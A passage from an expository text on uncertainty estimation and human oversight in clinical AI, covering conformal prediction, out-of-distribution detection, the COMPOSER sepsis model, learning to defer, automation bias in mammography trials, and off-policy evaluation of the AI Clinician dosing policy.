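The guarantee holds even though the sets for the smaller group omit the true diagnosis almost half the time. If that group consists of patients with a rare and dangerous condition, they may suffer most of the harm.

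*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual patient from a finite data set without further assumptions. A hospital can instead compute a separate threshold for each group of patients, but for $\alpha = 0.1$ it needs at least nine held-out cases per group. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population would supply about five of the 99 held-out cases, so the hospital would have to collect more from that group. It would also have to know in advance which groups matter.

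### Inputs unlike the training data

Prediction sets don't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. A model trained to recognize three diseases can only include those three in its prediction set, even if the patient has a fourth. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the prediction.

Many detectors reuse the trained classifier. Some flag an input when the classifier's highest probability is low. Others flag an input when its features, the numbers the network computes just before its final output, are far from those of the training examples.

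Both approaches can only detect differences that the network represents. Consider a network that reduces each input $x$ to one feature, $\phi(x) = w \cdot x$. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by $v$, and $w \cdot v = 0$, then

$$\phi(x+v) = w \cdot x + w \cdot v = \phi(x).$$

The feature is the same for both, so a detector that uses it can't tell them apart, however large $v$ is.

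Training tends to leave a model blind to some kinds of novelty. The National Academies committee explains that a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its classes. A network that learned to tell cars from lorries by their length might therefore classify a horse-drawn cart as a car. Training without labels doesn't remove the problem, because the network then learns features that capture how the training data vary. If the data never varied in some way, the features may not reflect novelty of that kind.

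Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it always ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. The network had learned features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share many of them.

Detectors that rely on the classifier's probabilities did poorly too. Li and colleagues tested them on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that let 95 percent of familiar images pass. On average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images also passed. The detectors also flagged some familiar images as unfamiliar. A familiar photograph that shows several objects can have several correct labels, so the classifier spreads its probability among them, which makes the photograph look unfamiliar.

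The obvious remedies all have drawbacks:

- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed on hamsters and mice.
- **Training the network to be uncertain about unusual images.** This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.
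- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself.** Ensembles do this by comparing several networks. More familiar data makes the networks agree more, possibly on unfamiliar inputs too, and in one experiment with a related method, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Larger networks.** These do better, but even the largest one tested left some unfamiliar images with features that looked the same as those of familiar ones.

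Some of the information a classifier discards may be recoverable. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights in a trained network suppress features that don't help with classification but could reveal an unfamiliar object. Their detector combines the features before and after this suppression. It significantly outperformed earlier methods, but it can't use information that the network never extracted.

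Li and colleagues call the approach fundamentally flawed. They are right that the lack of an alarm is poor evidence that an input is familiar, but an alarm can still be worth acting on. A detector that catches a third of unfamiliar inputs prevents some accidents, as long as nobody relaxes the other safeguards because of it.

### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, a neural network used in hospital practice at the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. It withholds a prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

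Every hour, the model condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. It compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as atypical as the new case. If the share is 5 percent or less for both sets, the model marks the case as indeterminate and gives no risk score. For example, if 30 of 1,000 sepsis examples and 10 of 1,000 non-sepsis examples are at least as atypical, the shares are 3 and 1 percent, so the model gives no risk score.

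Although the cut-off is 5 percent, the check rejected between 14 and 25 percent of hourly cases, depending on the hospital and department. The designers chose the reference examples partly for having few missing measurements, so the check also screens out poor data. It rejected cases without sepsis about twice as often as cases with it. In the median patient group, it rejected every relevant hour for only 1.1 percent of patients with sepsis. But the check compares cases using features that the network learned, so it can have the same blind spots as other detectors.

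In the intensive care units of a second hospital system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The check may not account for the whole difference, because the two models also differed in other ways. About 24 percent of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, compared with 23 percent of the simpler network's. Such similar precision is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold difference in false alarms if both models caught about 80 percent of cases, as intended.

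### Did fewer patients die?

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied two emergency departments before and after they began using COMPOSER in December 2022. COMPOSER's alerts went to nurses, who told a doctor in about 55 percent of cases. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after.

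| | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full recommended treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The estimated reduction in deaths is 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.5 points. Mortality fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter. But a prediction is weaker evidence than a comparison group, which the study lacked because both departments used the alerts.

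The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The alerts may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so if the alerts led doctors to treat milder infections, the death rate could have fallen without anyone being saved. The two groups were about equally ill at the start, which makes this less likely. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't prove cause and effect and that they did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

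The results are encouraging for the alert system as a whole, but they don't show what the indeterminate check contributed, because no group of patients had the alerts without it.

### Reading the notes in doubtful cases

A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model for ambiguous cases, while the original check still screens out unfamiliar ones. The system sends an alert whenever the risk score exceeds 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the doctors' notes for symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. In these cases, the system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

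On past records, the share of correct alerts rose from 22.6 to 52.9 percent, while the share of sepsis patients detected barely changed, from 72.9 to 72.1 percent. In a live test on 754 emergency visits, 58.2 percent of alerts were correct, compared with 25.1 percent for the original model. However, the scoring was lenient, so the real improvement is probably smaller. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis and it was among the top five conditions, but counted as false only if the patient didn't have sepsis and it ranked first. The test also couldn't measure any effect on patients, because staff didn't see the alerts.

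### When conditions keep changing

COMPOSER compares new patients with fixed reference sets. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, instead adjusts its prediction sets as results come in. It replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

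The long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of data, with no need for exchangeability. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method returns every possible value and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method returns nothing and must miss. The working value therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, which limits how far the misses can run ahead of or behind their target. After $T$ predictions,

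$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be as high as 28 percent. After 100,000, it must be within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

Even a perfect long-run coverage rate is a poor guide to any single prediction. For example, a method that returned every possible value nine times out of ten, and no values the tenth time, would have exactly 90 percent coverage but useless predictions. A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, but using them to infer coverage at a given time requires the data to be sufficiently smooth.

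Tight control of the long-run rate can make individual predictions worse. If each of a million predictions had exactly a 10 percent chance of missing, the number of misses would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300. The bound above allows a difference of at most 181, so the method has to keep correcting for ordinary chance, even when conditions are stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can hold the miss rate to within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its target and still do about as well on stable data as split conformal prediction. They also prove that a limit that shrinks faster forces larger errors in the coverage of individual predictions.

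### Correcting a learned safety filter

The same update can adjust a safety filter that uses a neural network as its value function, such as a filter for a machine that steers by camera images. These filters usually switch to the backup policy when the network's estimate falls below a fixed threshold, but the estimate may be too high, especially in situations that were rare in training.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, lower a network's estimate of an action's safety by a margin that depends on recent errors. After each step, their method, ACoFi, recalculates the safety value from the next image and records how much too high the earlier estimate was. The adaptive rule then sets the margin from these records. For example, if the network gives an action a value of 2 and the margin is 0.5, the lower bound is 1.5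 and the action goes ahead. If recent estimates have been far too high and the margin has grown to 2.5, the bound for the same action is −0.5 and the backup takes over.

In the long run, the recalculated value is guaranteed to fall below the predicted bound in at most a share $\alpha$ of steps. In a simulation of a simple car, Huriot and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and the step size to 0.05. If the working value of $\alpha$ also starts at 0.2, the formula allows the recalculated value to fall below the bound in up to 137 of 600 steps.

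The guarantee covers the long-run average of errors and does not limit when they occur. They could all occur as the car approaches an obstacle, when one wrong approval may leave it unable to stop. The proof for an ordinary safety filter requires every approval to be correct, so a guarantee about the average is not enough. The recalculated value also comes largely from the same network. If the network fails to detect an obstacle in both images, the two values agree and the method records no error. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not claim that the learned backup policy is safe.

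They also tested ACoFi in Safety Gymnasium, on a car that had to reach a series of goals using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Steps the network rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287 | 5.9 |
| Filter with fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 20 | 0.8 |

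At $\alpha = 0.2$, ACoFi cut the number of unsafe steps by about three-quarters compared with the fixed threshold, without reaching fewer goals. But with either filter, the car reached about 80 percent fewer goals than it did without one. The counts of unsafe steps rely on the network's own estimates, and the paper does not report collisions, so the improvement in actual safety may be larger or smaller.

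A more cautious design, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar states to the failure set. Before deployment, it uses conformal prediction to set a limit on the model's uncertainty, and the filter then steers the machine away from states that exceed it. Huriot and colleagues object that this can keep a machine out of places that are new but harmless. UNISafe also works only if its uncertainty measure rises in unfamiliar states, where the detectors that Li and colleagues tested often failed.

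## When does handing a decision to a person make it safer?

A system with good uncertainty estimates can pass its doubtful cases to a person, which is called deferral. This makes the system safer only if the person does better than the model on those cases. Deferral also takes up the person's time, and a doctor who is checking one scan is not looking at another.

### The deferral rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs $C$ and a person's review costs $r$. For the case at hand, the model errs with probability $p_m$ and the person with probability $p_h$. The system should defer when

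$$p_m C > p_h C + r.$$

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 1 and the human reviewer is wrong 5 percent of the time. Deferring to the reviewer then costs 6 on average. If the model has an 8 percent chance of being wrong, letting it decide costs 8, so the system should defer. At 5.5 percent, letting the model decide costs 5.5, so it should decide even though the reviewer is slightly more accurate, because the improvement isn't worth the reviewer's time. If an error cost 1,000 instead, deferring this second case would cost 51 and letting the model decide would cost 55, so the system should defer.

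An uncertainty score estimates only $p_m$, and the person's average error rate is a poor substitute for $p_h$. Suppose a radiologist errs on 5 percent of all scans but on 12 percent of blurred ones, and the model errs on 8 percent of the blurred scans. A rule that used the 5 percent average would send the blurred scans to the radiologist and raise the expected cost from 8 to 13.

### Learning when to defer

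Engineers can train a model and its deferral rule together if they have records of an expert's answers. In the method of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, a classifier gets one extra output, "defer", next to its outputs for the labels. All the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For each training example, the algorithm tries to minimise

$$-\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

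where $q$ stands for the outputs, $y$ is the true label and $m$ is the expert's answer. The first term rewards a high output for the true label. The second rewards a high output for "defer", but only on examples that the expert got right. In use, the system follows whichever output is largest.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that when review is free, minimising this loss gives the right rule, which is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be correct as the model's best guess. For example, suppose a scan has a 70 percent chance of showing pneumonia and a 30 percent chance of showing heart failure, and the expert would be right 90 percent of the time. Dividing each number by their total, 190, gives ideal outputs of 37 percent for pneumonia, 16 percent for heart failure and 47 percent for deferring. The system defers because that output is the largest. Engineers can also add a penalty for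 each review to the loss.

A simpler approach is to train the model alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. This can work badly if the model is too simple to learn every kind of case. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, and the expert is always right on the larger one. The model can only separate the classes with a straight line. If it is trained alone, it learns a line that fits neither group well. Joint training lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

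If the expert is unavailable, a model specialised in this way may do badly on the cases it never had to learn, much as some policies trained behind a safety filter fail without the filter.

### When the expert gets tired

A learned deferral rule relies on records of the expert's past accuracy, which may have changed since. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that in a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning.

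If fatigue raises the human error rate in the first example from 5 to 9 percent, the loss from deferring rises from 6 to 10. The model should then keep the case where its own error rate is 8 percent, but a fixed rule would still defer it.

Deferral can also tire the person who receives the cases. A system that hands over every slightly doubtful case in the morning may leave the radiologist exhausted when a difficult one arrives in the afternoon. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual load.

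One paper models deferral to a person as a constrained Markov decision process. The state includes the number of cases the person has already handled, and the constraints limit the expected number of deferrals. In simulations on four image datasets, the method was more accurate than earlier ones when the same share of cases was deferred. But the simulated experts followed the type of fatigue curve that the method had been trained on, and they never recovered from fatigue during a session.

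Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, to track how often the expert has recently been right, without assuming a particular curve. On chest X-rays, their system scored 0.836 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.792 for a rule that ignored changes within the day. The radiologist was simulated, and the team exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a hospital could be much smaller.

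They also replayed real answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance. In the simulated version of this task, most of the improvement came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a rule that depends only on the time of day. Feedback matters more when a person has an unusually bad day, but the system gets it only for deferred cases, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect that the person has recovered.

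### Sharing the work in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors interpret images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure that used a model to decide whose images needed a second reading.

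The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. They always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

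| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were the trial's main outcome, because they include those the radiologists missed. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher, and the upper limit of 18 percent narrowly met that criterion. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026),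 a press text carried by ecancer, presents the 12 percent reduction as established, which the data do not support.

The rise in the share of cancers detected at screening, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, is significant but needs careful interpretation. The group with AI had 76 more cancers detected at screening, but only 11 fewer between screenings. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the other 65 probably have undetected counterparts in the standard group. Some of those will appear at a later screening, and others might never cause harm. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The least aggressive kind of early cancer did not increase. This suggests that detecting these cancers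 early was useful, but later screening rounds will have to confirm it.

The reduction in workload is much clearer. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, the same reduction as in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In that analysis, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated that the reduction by then would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

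The interim data also help explain why dropping most second readings did so little damage. Screening detected one cancer for every 14 examinations among women with a score of 10, one for every 212 among those with scores of 8 and 9, and about one for every 5,000 among those with scores of 1 to 7. A second reader has little to find in the lowest group. Under the deferral rule, even the first reading in that group might not seem worthwhile, but the trial did not test omitting it, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing radiologists.

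The radiologists often disagreed with the software. They had instructions to call back women it ranked in the highest-risk 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39 percent. This probably helped keep false alarms at the usual level.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. It also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too heavily on the software once they believe it is safe.

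### Do people catch the model's errors?

The deferral rule assumes the model does not affect the person's error rate. But people often see the model's answer before they decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changes doctors' decisions. The researchers gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each, from a pool of 24 patients with sepsis. For each case, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

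Every doctor worked under four conditions. In the first, they had no advice. In the second, they saw what other doctors had prescribed. In the third, they saw a suggestion from the AI Clinician, a system that learned dosing from hospital records. In the fourth, they saw the suggestion with an explanation of which patient data had influenced it most. The table gives the average difference from the doses doctors chose without advice.

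| Advice | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI suggestion | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI suggestions had a significant effect, and explanations did not add to it. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the advice more closely. Because the measure ignores whether a dose went up or down, ordinary variation between doctors probably accounts for part of every figure. The experiment also can't show whether the advice made treatment better or worse, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients.

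Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can show whether handing a decision to a person makes it safer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. In another experiment, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

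Effects this large can make showing people the model's answer worse than withholding it. In the case with an 8 percent model error rate, suppose a reviewer accepts every right answer but corrects only 20 percent of the wrong ones, about the rate for the inexperienced radiologists. The final error rate is 6.4 percent, and the review brings the total cost to 7.4. Handing over the case without the model's answer would cost 6. If the reviewer corrects 45 percent of the wrong answers, the cost falls to 5.4, and showing the answer is better.

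Other evidence suggests a smaller problem. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong computer advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Much of the evidence for bias came from online workers who had no stake or expertise in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone is not reliable protection.

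### Trust and skill

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at a US hospital group. Of those surveyed, 79 percent agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44 percent would trust them for critically ill patients.

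This caution is sensible, but it may not affect behaviour. The survey used hypothetical situations, and most respondents had never used AI in their clinical work. In the dosing experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how closely they followed its suggestions.

Relying on a model may also stop people from learning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on knowledge work in which fluent help from language models made people feel they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. If the same happens to doctors, a deferral rule based on their error rates from before the model was introduced will underestimate their errors a few years later.

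The Swedish trial was not designed to detect a loss of skill. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read images with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided. In routine use, a hospital would have to schedule sessions without AI, which would also give it current figures for human error.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer helps most when they have information that the model lacks. In the interim results of the Swedish trial, 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 were called back, 114 of them because they had reported symptoms such as a lump. Software that reads only images can't take those symptoms into account.

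The reviewer's judgement should also be independent. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. Reviewers can also judge a case without seeing the model's result. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each image this way, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had found anything. This protects the radiologists' independence, but two of them still have to read every image.

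Reviewers need enough time to reach their own conclusion. If a driver takes five seconds to understand the situation after a car hands over control, a car moving at 20 m/s will travel 100 metres in that time. In an emergency, a backup policy that brakes at once is safer than a person who has not been paying attention. Even without a deadline, the effort needed to correct an error matters. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work.

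A reviewer must also have the authority to overrule the model. The Swedish radiologists had it and used it often. A hospital would weaken that authority, without formally removing it, if it asked doctors for a written justification each time they rejected the software's advice but not when they accepted it.

A second opinion adds little if the person and the model make the same mistakes. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first of two radiologists on 249,402 past Danish screenings. With the system set to match the first radiologists' overall detection rate, it flagged 1,292 cancers and they flagged 1,291, but some of the cancers were different. The system flagged 126 that were diagnosed only after the screening had cleared the woman, while the first radiologists flagged 39. It flagged 86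 fewer than they did of the cancers that the screening had detected. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the radiologists' own decisions determined which cancers counted as detected. Still, the system flagged over a fifth of the cancers that the screening had missed, and a radiologist who looked at those images again would have had a chance to find them.

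## How can a treatment policy be judged before it reaches patients?

A recommended drug dose is harder to check than a diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a model was right to mark a mammogram as suspicious, but each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees how another would have turned out. Before a hospital uses a learned dosing policy on patients, it needs some evidence of whether they would do better under it than under their doctors' current decisions.

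A dosing policy cannot learn by trial and error on patients, as a robot can in a simulator, because its errors would injure or kill people. The number of trials would also be enormous. The AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing system from the experiment on doctors' decisions, distinguishes 750 patient conditions and 25 combinations of doses. Trying every combination ten times in every condition would take 187,500 experiments, many of them with treatments that no doctor would choose. There is also no good simulator of sepsis to take the patients' place, according to *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

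Developers train treatment policies on hospital records of what doctors gave and how the patients fared. They also have to estimate from those records how a new policy would perform, even though doctors made the recorded decisions. This estimation is called off-policy evaluation.

### Reweighting old records

The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would have. For patient $i$, the weight is a product over all the decisions $k$ in the stay:

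$$w_i=\prod_k \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_k\mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(u_k\mid x_k)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment $u_k$ in the patient's state $x_k$, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. Suppose doctors give a high dose to 20 percent of patients in some state, and the new policy always gives it. A patient who received the high dose then has a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$ and stands in for five patients, while one who received a low dose has a weight of zero. After two such decisions, a patient who received the high dose both times has a weight of 25.

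Weighted importance sampling estimates the value of the new policy as

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the patient's outcome, for example 100 for survival and −100 for death. The ordinary version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average, but a few huge weights can make it useless. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, got estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted version can't leave that range, but it is biased when the data are sparse.

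The effective sample size gives a rough idea of how much information the weighted records contain:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 50 patients each have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is $100^2/2550$, or about 4. The estimate is then about as uncertain as an average over four patients, and half of it depends on whether the patient with the weight of 50 lived.

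### Few patients match for long

Suppose doctors agree with a policy on 90 percent of decisions, independently each time. With one decision every four hours, a patient has 24 decisions in four days, and the policy matches the whole treatment of only $0.9^{24}$, or about 8 percent, of patients. With 80 percent agreement, the share is about 0.5 percent. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, patients whose treatment differed from it even once have a weight of zero.

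Gottesman and colleagues measured this loss in the records of sepsis patients from a Boston hospital. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under their learned policy. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 did.

The patients who remain are also unusual. Those 25 stayed for about 15 hours on average, compared with about 52 for all patients, because a short and uneventful stay gives the doctors and the policy fewer chances to disagree. This selection can make a terrible policy look good. When the team evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, it scored higher on one estimator than both the doctors and the learned policy, because the estimate included only patients who had received neither treatment, and most of them had not needed either.

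Developers can spread the weights across more patients by letting the policy choose among several treatments. When evaluating the AI Clinician, its team assumed that the system would give its recommended treatment 99 percent of the time and divide the other 1 percent among the remaining 24 treatments. This gives every patient some weight, but a single disagreement with the clinicians' choice still makes that weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common treatment would, so the change adds very little information.

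Another remedy, called a doubly robust estimator, combines importance sampling with a model that predicts outcomes. This reduces the random error but introduces the model's errors. For example, Gottesman and colleagues discounted rewards by 5 percent per step, so over an average stay a value of about 50 would have meant that no patient died, but their outcome model predicted about 70.

They recommend policies that stay close to what doctors do, and warn against expecting to discover an excellent, untried treatment from old records. I see no mathematical way around this, because the records contain no outcomes to reweight for a treatment that no doctor gave.

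### What the records leave out

Data from more patients would reduce the overlap problem but would not remove confounding. A confounder is something that affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. If it is missing from the records, a treatment may appear better or worse than it is because the patients who received it were already likely to fare differently from other patients.

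Suppose 200 patients have identical recorded measurements, but half look much sicker to an experienced doctor. The high dose cuts deaths from 10 to 5 percent among those who look healthier and from 40 to 30 percent among those who look sicker. Doctors give it mostly to the patients who look sicker.

| | Deaths with high dose | Deaths with low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who look well | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
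| Patients who look ill | 24 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| All patients | 25 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

The records don't contain the patients' appearance, so an algorithm has only the last row, where the high dose seems deadlier. Importance sampling gives the same wrong answer because, from the recorded data, every patient appears to have had a 50 percent chance of the high dose, which makes all the weights equal. The estimated death rate is 25 percent if everyone receives the high dose and 16 percent if everyone receives the low one. The true rates are 17.5 and 25 percent. More records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

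No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so developers have to ask clinicians what else influences their decisions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) gives the example of a patient whose recorded fluid balance suggests they need more fluid, although a doctor at the bedside can see that the body is already waterlogged.

Treatments that are rare in the data can cause a related error. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, while there were almost no records of leaving them untreated. The algorithm therefore rated the rarely tried option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

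### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records, for use in intensive care. Sepsis patients often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors to keep their blood circulating, but doctors disagree on how much of each to give and when.

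The developers used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of data from each stay, split it into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They then sorted the steps into 750 clusters of similar patients and treated each cluster as one state. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. A policy gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

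The team built a model of the disease by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would avoid treatments doctors rarely gave. They repeated the process 500 times with different clusters and kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound. Picking the best of 500 estimates favours lucky ones, so they tested the chosen policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units.

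Weighted importance sampling gave an estimated value of 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the AI sepsis policy. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for doctors. Imperial College London reported in a press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system's decisions matched or were better than the doctors' 98 percent of the time. At that point, no patient had been treated on the system's advice.

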